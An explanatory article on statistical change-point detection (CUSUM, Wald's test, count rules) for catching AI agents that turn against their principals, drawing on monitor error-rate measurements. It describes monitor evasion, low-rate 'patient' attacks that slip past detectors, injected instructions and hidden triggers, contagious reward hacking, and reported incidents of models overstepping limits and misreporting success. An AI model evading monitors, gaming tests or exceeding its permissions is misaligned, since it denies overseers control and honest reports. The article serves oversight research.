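# Sequential change-point detection for AI agents that turn from cooperative to adversarial

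## The problem of noticing that an agent has turned

Sequential change-point detection is a branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time from a process that may change at an unknown moment. The aim is to detect the change soon after it happens. Engineers use it to catch a machine that has drifted out of tolerance, and epidemiologists use it to catch the start of an outbreak. Its use on AI agents is newer. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, sometimes for hundreds of steps, by calling tools, sending messages and editing files. It may begin a run by serving its principals (the people or organisation it works for) and later start to act against them. A second program, the monitor, judges each step, but its judgements are often wrong. The problem is to use those judgements to detect as early as possible that an agent has turned, without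 constantly raising false alarms about agents that have not.

### Verdicts and flagged steps

A step is one action by the agent (a tool call, message or edit). The monitor, usually another language model, reads the step with some of the preceding context and returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a suspicion score. A flagged step is one the monitor judges suspicious. Monitors flag some innocent steps because, for example, deleting a directory looks much the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying evidence. They can also miss a harmful step that resembles routine work.

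The examples below assume a monitor that flags 5% of innocent steps and 80% of harmful ones. These round numbers are illustrative. In a run of 200 innocent steps, the monitor will flag about 10 on average, though chance will often make it 7 or 13. Anyone who treated each flag as proof of bad intent would shut down almost every long run, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

A turned agent does not do harm at every step. It still has to read files and compile code, and most of what it does is the work it would have done anyway. The share of its steps that are harmful is the attack rate, and in the example it is 20%. The flag rate, meaning the share of all steps that the monitor flags, follows from the attack rate *a*:

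flag rate = 0.05 × (1 − *a*) + 0.80 × *a* = 0.05 + 0.75*a*

Before the agent turns, *a* is zero and the flag rate is 5%, written p₀. Afterwards, *a* is 0.2 and the flag rate is 20%, written p₁. In 100 steps by the turned agent, the monitor flags about 20, of which 16 are harmful and four are innocent. It misses another four harmful steps. A more patient agent that attacked on only 2% of its steps would raise the flag rate from 5% to 6.5%, which is far harder to detect.

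How strongly a single flagged step suggests that an agent has turned depends on how common turned agents are. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research lab Transluce and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. Neither behaviour amounts to turning on one's principals, but 2% can serve as a rough guess at the share of agents that have turned. If 20 of 1,000 agents have turned and the monitor checks one step from each agent, it flags steps from about 4 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 4 of the 53 flagged steps, or roughly 7.5%, come from an agent that has turned.

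Evidence has to accumulate over many steps. Over 20 steps, a cooperative agent averages one flagged step and a turned agent averages four. The counts still overlap, because a turned agent has at most one flagged step about 7% of the time.

### Alarms, delay and harm

The change point is the step at which the agent starts acting adversarially. People watching the run don't know when it occurs, or whether it occurs at all. A detector is a rule for deciding, from the verdicts so far, when to raise an alarm, which declares that the agent has turned. An alarm is false if it comes before the change point or if the agent never turns. The average run length is the mean number of steps before a false alarm on an agent that never turns. Detection delay is the number of steps from the change point to the alarm. Harm before the alarm is the number of harmful acts, or the total damage they do, between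 the change point and when somebody stops the agent.

A short example shows how these quantities trade off against each other. Suppose the agent cooperates for steps 1 to 200 and the change point is step 201. We compare three crude detectors: the first raises an alarm after one flagged step, the second after two in a row, and the third after three in a row. The figures below assume that each verdict is independent of the earlier ones.

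| Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm in steps 1–200 | Average run length | Average step of the alarm, if none came earlier | Average detection delay | Average harmful acts before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged step | nearly 100% | 20 | 205 | 5 | 1 |
| Two in a row | 38% | 420 | 230 | 30 | 6 |
| Three in a row | 2% | 8,420 | 355 | 155 | 31 |

The harm column is the delay multiplied by the attack rate, assuming the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds. If it keeps working for ten more steps while a person reads the alarm, that adds two harmful acts to every row.

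The first detector is useless because it almost always raises a false alarm before the change point. The second raises a false alarm in more than a third of runs, and a team that has to investigate that many will probably start ignoring them. The third raises few enough false alarms to be usable, but it allows 31 harmful acts before it detects the change. That may be tolerable if each act is opening a file without permission, but not if even one sends a company's customer database to a stranger.

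Counting flags in a row also wastes information in the verdicts. Five flagged steps out of seven is strong evidence at these rates, but the third detector raises no alarm if the two unflagged steps keep the flags from forming a long enough streak. Detectors that add up evidence across the whole run catch the change much sooner for the same number of false alarms. Even with these detectors, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

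### How an agent comes to turn

A cooperative agent could become adversarial in the middle of a run in several ways. One is an injected instruction, where an outsider plants text in a web page, an email or a code comment, and the agent reads it as part of its work and follows the outsider from then on. Another is a hidden trigger, where someone has trained the model to behave well until a particular phrase, date or file appears. In both cases the change is likely to be abrupt, and an investigator with the full record can often identify the step that caused it.

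An agent may also have had its own goal from the start and hidden it until it had an opportunity to act, such as when it first obtained a password. The change point then marks a change in the agent's conduct but not in its goal, and the agent has some control over when the change happens and how gradual it is. Anthropic (2026) looked for similar behaviour in simulations with models from six developers. It distinguished cases in which a model pursues its own motivation from "harmful compliance", in which the model carries out a user's harmful request. The distinction matters for a monitor because a compliant agent has not turned on its user, even though it may be harming other people.

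The last route is imitation of other agents, which has been measured well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to abort and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record held a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

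Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and results varied considerably between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases and never cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A harmful act that a monitor catches can therefore still change the behavior of the next agent that reads about it.

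The study provides only limited evidence of change within a run, though. Most of its comparisons are between separate groups of agents under different conditions, so they show the effect of exposure without tracking the same agent before and after. The closest it comes to tracking change over time is in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. After one planted agent began to cheat, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later, or to only 12% where honest agents posted warnings. A rise in the group's overall share can hide many abrupt changes by individual agents at different times.

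The change also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those who had begun with an empty record. These results give some reason to doubt the simplest change-point models, which assume that an agent stays turned once it has turned.

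Cheating on a programming test is also much milder than hostility, since the agents wanted to pass and didn't need to wish anyone harm to do so. The experiments are still relevant because they show that something an agent reads while working can raise its rate of misconduct from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, even with the same model and the same prohibition. Vaid also found that verdicts can be wrong. The automatic detector in the first experiment had a precision of 0.78, so more than a fifth of the submissions it flagged turned out, on a blind reading, not to be cheats. A revised version reached a precision of at least 0.994 in the next six experiments.

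### A delay of 72 days

In practice, detection delays can be far longer than those in the table. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police learned of it on October 7. By then the tip had long been in spam, and no homicide investigator had received it.

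Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of unintended action: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting at data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a fetch tool. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It ranks them well below the incidents it had disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

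Calling the police tip a case of an agent turning would be a stretch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that the model was producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company describes most of the other behaviours as cases of "persistence", in which the model cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence could also change an agent's behaviour in the middle of a run, at the step where the task first gets stuck, without any hostile aim.

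Change-point detection is poorly suited to catching a single false tip, because it needs a raised rate of suspicious steps. Blocking form submissions would have helped more. The case does show why the unit of delay matters, though. The table measures delay in steps, and an agent may take 30 steps in a few minutes, whereas the 72 days are calendar time. A detector that needs only 30 verdicts gives no protection if nobody runs it on the record for ten weeks.

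### Where the methods come from

The mathematics goes back to the Second World War, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for industrial quality control at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. An inspector using the test adds up the evidence item by item and stops as soon as there is enough to accept or reject a batch, often well before completing a fixed sample. The authorities classified the work, and Wald published it in 1945. Alan Turing had independently developed a similar procedure while breaking Enigma messages at Bletchley Park.

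Wald's test chooses between two descriptions of the whole sequence, so it suits an agent that was either cooperative or adversarial from its first step. E. S. Page's 1954 paper "Continuous inspection schemes" dealt with a production process that starts well and goes wrong at an unknown time, and it introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev gave the problem a Bayesian form by assigning probabilities to the possible times of the change. He looked for the rule that detects the change with the shortest average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a set level.

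In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a short discussion article for *The American Statistician*, Xie (2026) argues for applying these tools to deployed language models. Xie proposes treating each interaction as a record of the prompt, the response and any feedback, and reducing it to a score for a property such as safety. One then estimates how the score behaves in a reference period and raises an alarm the first time a running statistic of the scores crosses a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, as in Page's factory. An alarm might lead to an audit, a human review or the suspension of a feature.

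Xie's article makes an argument and contains no experiments. It is mostly concerned with shifts in calibration, hallucination or refusals after a model update or a change of users, though it also lists adversarial use. An agent that turns on its principals is harder to detect because it may have reasons to keep its score looking normal.

Xie points out that the steps of a run are not independent, because earlier replies, tool outputs and user feedback all shape what a model does next. The figures in the table above assume independence. If a cooperative agent spends forty steps clearing out old directories, and the monitor tends to flag deletions, the false positives will cluster. Three flags in a row may then occur many times more often than once in 8,420 steps, even though the long-run flag rate is still exactly 5%.

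## Turning monitor verdicts into evidence

Before building a detector for a real deployment, a team has to replace the illustrative 5% and 80% with measured rates, because every later calculation depends on them. This mostly means having people read a sample of steps, label the harmful ones, and compare their labels with the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's false-positive rate is the share of innocent steps it flags, and its catch rate is the share of harmful steps it flags.

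### Measuring the monitor

A detector needs error rates for single actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports them for a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

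The miss rate for real overeager actions is much less certain than the false-positive rate, because it comes from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate represents only nine misses, and its interval is 9% to 30%. Harmful examples are nearly always scarce, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. For the synthetic attempts, the interval is 4% to 7%, entirely below the one for real actions. A team that tested only on the synthetic set would have estimated a miss rate one third of the rate for real actions.

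These intervals assume independent steps, so clustered false positives make them too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole runs many times and measure how much the false-positive rate varies.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two more test sets for later versions of the classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers, and after some hardening it missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Across all the test sets, miss rates for this one product range from about 6% to 17%. This variation is the reason to take labelled runs from the deployment the detector will watch.

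The same study shows that a monitor's error rates can change during a run. The human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed constant. Fading attention changes the flag rate even when the agent has not changed, so a tired reviewer's verdicts are poor input for a change-point detector.

Innocent steps also vary in how suspicious they look. An agent that honestly fails at a task may leave retries and workarounds that look much like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore reports a monitor's false alarm rate separately for honest failures and honest successes. If the rate is higher for honest failures, a single average will be too low for an agent stuck on a hard problem.

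Label errors can also inflate a monitor's measured false-positive rate. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) released 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks for testing monitors. People reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If a monitor flags 5% of benign runs and 85% of bad ones, it would flag 9.8% of a set labelled benign in which 6% are actually bad, so its false-positive rate would appear nearly double the true one. METR tests its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

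Reviewing only the runs that the monitor passed would not solve the problem either, because the safe runs it accepts may not resemble the safe runs it wrongly rejects (*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, 2026). A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias. The team can add extra flagged steps to the sample if it weights them correctly afterwards.

### Error rates for whole runs

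METR's tests gave a monitor an entire run and asked whether it contained misconduct. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests a year later with GPT-5 and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of what appears to be the same study, reports 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

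That ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common misconduct is. An auditor that catches 98% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would raise three false alarms for every two catches if about 3.3% of runs were bad. If 2% were bad, the rate Zhang found for severe monitor evasion, it would raise five false alarms for every two catches. METR's data can't show which rate is closer to the true one, because METR searched for the bad runs it collected and says their frequency is not a meaningful base rate. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but do not look feasible when nearly every case must be caught.

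The sandbagging figure may also overstate monitor performance. METR produced those runs by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then editing mentions of the instruction out of its reasoning. It warns that the results are often obvious.

| Monitor | What it judges | Innocent cases flagged | Harmful cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | one action | 8.5% | 93% (real), 98% (synthetic) |
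| Anthropic, both stages | one action | 0.4% | 83% (real), 94% (synthetic) |
| METR, best monitors | whole run | 5% (fixed) | 80–90% |
| Hall and Thompson, best auditors | whole run | 5% (fixed) | nearly all reward hacking, about 80% of sandbagging |

A whole-run false-positive rate is the wrong p₀ for a step-by-step detector. If one flagged step were enough to flag a 200-step run, keeping false positives to 5% of runs would require a per-step false-positive rate of about 0.026%, roughly 200 times lower.

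Some systems judge each action separately and then apply a counting rule. The auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) grades actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and marks a run as unsafe after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. It detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly marked 11.8% of safe ones. A fixed count does not adjust for the length of the run. If 5% of innocent steps are flagged, as in the running example, 99.8% of innocent 200-step runs would collect at least three flags.

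### What one verdict is worth

A better rule weighs each verdict by how much more likely it is after the change point than before. In the running example, the monitor flags a step with probability p₀ = 0.05 before the change and p₁ = 0.20 after it, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 4. By Bayes' rule, one flag quadruples the odds that the agent has turned, which is why a 2% starting chance became about 7.5% in the earlier example. An unflagged step has probability 0.95 before the change and 0.80 after it, so its ratio is 0.842 and it lowers the odds slightly.

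The ratios of independent verdicts multiply. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each verdict adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

flagged step: ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4 = +1.386

unflagged step: ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.172

About eight unflagged steps cancel the evidence from one flagged step. Five flagged steps out of seven give a total log-likelihood ratio of 6.59, which means a turned agent is about 730 times as likely as a cooperative one to produce such a sequence. The crude rule of three flagged steps in a row could miss it.

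The information per step is the average of these amounts after the change:

0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 = 0.140

Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Before the change, the average is 0.05 × 1.386 − 0.95 × 0.172 = −0.094. A running total of the evidence therefore tends to fall while the agent cooperates and rise after it turns adversarial, and CUSUM uses this reversal to detect the change.

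These weights are only as accurate as the measured rates. If the team flagged 50 of 1,000 innocent steps, the confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 3.8% to 6.5%, and the weight of a flagged step falls from about 1.61 to 1.18 across that range.

Information per step is also a way to compare monitors that make different mistakes. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that blocks 8.5% of innocent actions and misses 6.6% of real overeager ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flags, which lowers false positives to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. With an attack rate of 20%, the first stage alone would supply 0.127 nats per step and the two together 0.483. Using both stages gives a change-point detector almost four times as much information, despite the extra misses, because their flags are so rarely mistakes. The first stage alone could well be better for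 blocking a single catastrophic command, because it misses fewer harmful actions.

The attack rate has an even larger effect. The patient agent attacks on only 2% of its steps, a tenth as often, and the information per step falls to 0.0022 nats, about one sixty-fourth as much.

### Graded scores

Many monitors produce a score but use only whether it crosses a threshold. In one of the defences in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, a small model scores every message and tool call from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, and the system blocks anything at or above 0.5. Actions that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both blocked, but the difference between those scores can matter a lot when accumulating evidence.

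Suppose the monitor in the running example divides its flags into "suspicious" and "highly suspicious", with the rates below. The overall rates are still 5% and 80%.

| Verdict | Share of innocent steps | Share of harmful steps | Share of a turned agent's steps | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 95% | 20% | 80% | −0.172 |
| Suspicious | 4% | 30% | 9.2% | +0.833 |
| Highly suspicious | 1% | 50% | 10.8% | +2.380 |

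The information per step is now 0.196 nats, 40% more than before, with the same monitor and the same steps. In general, merging grades can never increase the information, and it leaves it unchanged only if the merged grades had the same likelihood ratio.

The size of the gain from real scores is less clear. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* found that false and true alarms often get similar scores, so ranking them leaves them mixed. In the extreme case, where both kinds of flag have a ratio of 4, grading them adds nothing. *ORBIT* logs every score, so a team with a similar system could easily measure the gain on its own labelled steps.

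### Learning the ratio

With three grades, a team can count how often each one occurs. A continuous score, or a dozen measurements per step, leaves too many possible values to count, and the team seldom knows the distributions. A trained classifier can supply the ratio instead. One collects equal numbers of steps from before and after known change points and trains the classifier to output the probability *q* that a step came after the change. If the training minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the ideal output satisfies

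ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = ln(p₁(*x*)/p₀(*x*))

where *x* stands for the classifier's input on that step. The right-hand side is the log-likelihood ratio. If the two samples differ in size, the left side also contains the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes, which one subtracts.

Labelled runs more often mark single steps as harmful or innocent. A classifier trained on those labels estimates *r*(*x*), the ratio for harmful against innocent steps, and the attack rate *a* converts it:

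log-likelihood ratio = ln(1 − *a* + *a* · *r*(*x*))

A flag in the running example has *r* = 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the formula gives ln(0.8 + 0.2 × 16) = ln 4 again. The formula also limits how much innocent-looking behaviour can count in an agent's favour. Even a certainly harmless step subtracts only 0.223, because a turned agent spends four steps in five on ordinary work.

*DeepLLR-CUSUM* used a small neural network in this way on hourly network data and on synthetic changes. Its detection delay was 1.2–1.3 samples, compared with 1.3–1.5 for a CUSUM that assumed Gaussian distributions. The gain is small because the Gaussian assumption already worked well there, but that assumption can fail badly, as it did with hallucinations.

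### Hallucination onset as a test case

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first hallucinated token (a word or part of a word) in a model's answer as a change point. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported passages. Its test set has 2,700 texts with about 341,000 tokens, and 943 of the texts contain a hallucination. Each token came with 33 measurements, including text statistics, a check on whether one text follows from another, and the probabilities the generating model gave its own words.

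The benchmark was a theorem of Gary Lorden's from 1971. To keep false alarms rare, a detector has to gather a certain amount of evidence before it stops, and each observation after the change supplies only so much on average. For a high average run length the delay is therefore at least about

ln(average run length) / information per observation

Itkin estimated the information at 3.5 nats per token. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lower bound on detection delay is (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Itkin then set five detectors to that false-alarm rate.

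| Detector | Mean delay among onsets caught, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming Gaussian measurements | about 41 | — |
| Logistic regression, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm when its output is high | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network feeding a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it already accumulates evidence to some extent. Its two versions had delays of 11 to 13 tokens, roughly nine or ten times the floor. But the delay column covers only the onsets that each detector caught, and the fastest detector caught the fewest, so some of its apparent speed may come from missing the difficult cases. To account for this, Itkin also counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, which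 gave delays of 56 to 66 tokens.

Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from judging each token better. Replacing the linear score with boosted trees saved 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5. The recurrent network's use of earlier context saved 1.9 more, which was within the noise.

Itkin traced much of the remaining gap to the score itself. The network's output realised only 0.78 of the available 3.5 nats, or 1/4.5. At that rate the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the observed delay was about twice that. The score's strong correlation from one token to the next does not by itself explain this last factor of two, since the standard correction for it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens. Itkin calls the factor a finite-horizon effect. The network caught onsets in about 11 tokens, well within the 22 or so over which its score stays correlated,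 and both formulas hold only for longer accumulation. Rescaling the score could not help, since multiplying every increment by a constant moves the threshold by the same factor. A more flexible recalibration recovered 12%. Adding measurements from five regenerated answers did not change the delay, even though they carried new information.

The floor of 1.3 tokens is only rough, because Lorden's result applies in the limit of very rare false alarms, and one per 100 tokens is not rare. The figure of 3.5 nats also assumes that the measurements are Gaussian, an assumption that worked very badly in the detector. An estimate without it gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Much of the 3.5 nats comes from a change in the measurements' spread, which a sum of scores cannot easily exploit. Itkin puts the shift in their averages at only 0.40 nats.

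The delay formula applies directly to agents. With 0.140 nats per step and one false alarm per 1,000 steps, it gives a delay of 6.9/0.140, or about 49 steps. The practice of reporting misses alongside delays also carries over. The finding that a better score matters more than accumulating evidence probably carries over less well. After one hallucinated token, the next was also hallucinated 91% of the time, and the average passage lasted only 11 tokens, so a detector had strong evidence briefly and then none. The turned agent in the running example acts harmfully on one step in five and may go on for hundreds of steps. No single verdict provides more than 1.386 nats, so a detector must add them up.

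### Counting in steps or in seconds

Classical CUSUM subtracts a small amount from its running total with each observation. Many monitoring systems instead let old evidence fade with a half-life in seconds, which amounts to the same thing when observations arrive at a steady pace. Agents work at an uneven pace, since a file read may take a second and a step that waits for human approval may take an hour.

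In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested what this does to a monitor, using 20 recorded coding runs of 25 to 59 actions each. The monitor kept a score for the agent's modelled "frustration". The score rose with signs of trouble, decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds and triggered an alarm whenever it was 0.7 or above. The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed each run with a fixed pause between actions and varied the length of the pause from one replay to the next.

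| Pause between actions | Runs that ever reached the threshold | Runs that then stayed above it at least 90% of the time | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's actions were identical in every row. At a fast pace the score had no time to decay and the alarm stayed on, while at a slow pace the score decayed between actions and the monitor raised no alarm, except in one run at 60 seconds. A much simpler score, which added 0.15 for each error and had the same half-life, produced the same pattern. A longer half-life would shift the range of pauses in which the alarm switches from on to off, but would not remove the switch.

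A per-step CUSUM on the same errors necessarily raised the same alarms at every pace, because its formula does not include time. But it subtracted 0.10 per step, while the error rates in the runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.64, so on nearly every run its total would climb whether or not anything had changed. The amounts a per-step CUSUM adds and subtracts still have to come from measured rates.

The experiment began as a correction to an earlier paper, in which Modgil had reported that the frustration monitor raised alarms almost constantly because frustration built up faster than it decayed. An audit left the alarm counts unchanged but showed that this explanation was wrong. The software had passed a time gap of zero between actions, so the score had never decayed.

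The second version of *Bistable by Construction* corrects three errors in the first. First, Modgil's timings of a live agent came from a scripted loop running the small model gpt-5.4-mini, with a median gap of 1.53 seconds, not from a logging hook in Claude Code. Second, the reported correlation of 0.53 between the pauses at which the two scores switched regime falls to −0.007 after allowing for each run's error rate. Third, the abstract had claimed that real coding agents work at a pace that keeps such an alarm on. The new version limits this claim to the setup Modgil measured, and cites a companion paper in which a production system with frontier models worked more slowly and, in its shorter sessions, never drove the score to its ceiling. These corrections don't affect the replay results.

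Counting in steps requires a fixed definition of a step. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, so an agent that chains ten commands gets one verdict rather than up to ten. File reads and edits inside the project never reach the classifier. A team that counts them as unflagged steps will measure a lower p₀ and p₁ than a team that leaves them out. Either convention works as long as the team uses the same one when it measures the monitor and when it runs the detector.

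## The sequential probability ratio test and CUSUM

### Count rules

The simplest detector counts flagged steps and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 flagged steps over an agent's lifetime. The monitor in the running example flags 5% of innocent steps, so an agent that never turns reaches the limit after 200 steps on average. A higher limit only postpones the false alarm. The detection delay also depends on how long the agent has been running. An agent that turns at its first step triggers the alarm after about 50 steps, while one that turns at step 101 already has about five flags and triggers it after about 25 more steps.

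Counting in blocks keeps old flags from accumulating. Suppose the detector checks blocks of 100 steps and raises an alarm at the end of any block with 12 or more flagged steps. A cooperative agent averages five flagged steps per block. Under the binomial distribution, it has a 0.43% chance of reaching 12, or about one false alarm in 23,500 steps. An agent that has turned adversarial averages 20 flagged steps per block and reaches 12 in nearly 99% of blocks.

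This rule's weakness is the boundaries between blocks. An agent usually turns partway through a block, when too few steps may remain for the count to reach 12, and the count restarts at zero in the next block. If the change point falls at random within a block, the mean delay is about 95 steps. Raising the alarm as soon as the twelfth flag arrives shortens the delay somewhat. A sliding window avoids the boundaries, but it needs a higher limit because there are many more windows in which 12 flags could occur by chance.

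Rules of this kind are old and still common. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, describes them as "run tests" in quality control and "counters" in engineering. Mobile phones use one to decide when to switch to another cell. According to TU Berlin's lecture notes *CUSUM and Change Detection*, a phone reports a neighbouring cell only after that cell's signal has been better for a set number of consecutive measurements, much like the three-flags-in-a-row detector. All count rules share a problem, which is that the window length has to be fixed in advance. A short window holds too little evidence to reveal a small rise in the flag rate, and a long one dilutes a recent change with steps from before it.

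### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two hypotheses about the whole run, with no fixed window. One is that the agent is cooperative throughout and the monitor flags 5% of its steps. The other is that the agent was adversarial from the start and the monitor flags 20%. The test keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios that starts at zero. Each flagged step adds 1.386, and each unflagged step subtracts 0.172. The test ends with the verdict "turned" if the total reaches an upper limit *a*, and with "cooperative" if it reaches a lower limit *b*.

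The limits follow from the error rates the team will accept. Let α be the chance of condemning a cooperative agent and β the chance of clearing a turned one. Every sequence of verdicts that ends at the upper limit is at least e^*a* times as likely to come from a turned agent as from a cooperative one. Taken together, these sequences have probability 1 − β if the agent has turned and α if it has not, so 1 − β must be at least α · e^*a*. The same reasoning at the lower limit shows that β is at most (1 − α) · e^*b*. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, treated both inequalities as equalities, which gives

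*a* = ln((1 − β)/α)

*b* = ln(β/(1 − α))

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the limits are ln 95 = 4.55 and ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99.

The equalities would be exact if the total always landed exactly on a limit, but it usually jumps past, and statisticians call the excess the overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that Wald's limits therefore do not strictly guarantee either error rate, although standard software uses them. Here the inequalities cap the true rates at 1.05% and 5.05%, so they can exceed the targets only slightly. Limits of ln(1/α) = 4.61 and ln β = −3.00 would guarantee 1% and 5%. In the running example, overshoot makes the test stricter. A flagged step usually carries the total well past 4.55, so the true false-positive rate is roughly 0.6%, but the test takes a few extra steps.

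The expected length of the test follows from Wald's identity. For independent steps with a fixed distribution, the mean total when the test stops equals the mean change per step times the mean number of steps. For a turned agent, the total ends near 4.55 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the other 5%, an average of 4.18. The total rises by 0.140 per step on average, so the test takes about 30 steps on average. For a cooperative agent, the average final total is −2.91 and the mean change per step is −0.094, which gives an average of 31 steps.

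Stopping early saves a lot of data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. The SPRT needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time. If the true probability of heads is 55%, halfway between the two hypotheses, the average rises to 234.5, because the evidence supports neither hypothesis over the other.

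Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as an SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof assigns a penalty to each kind of error and to each observation, then shows that an SPRT minimises the expected total penalty. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that a direct accounting of information gives the same theorem when there is no overshoot, but that the penalty argument is still needed otherwise. The theorem requires independent observations and two fully known distributions, one of which must hold for the entire run.

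The SPRT can't monitor an agent that may turn later, because the test ends once it accepts the agent as cooperative. A cooperative agent has about a 99% chance of passing, which takes about 31 steps. If the agent then turns at step 201, the test will have stopped adding up verdicts about 170 steps earlier.

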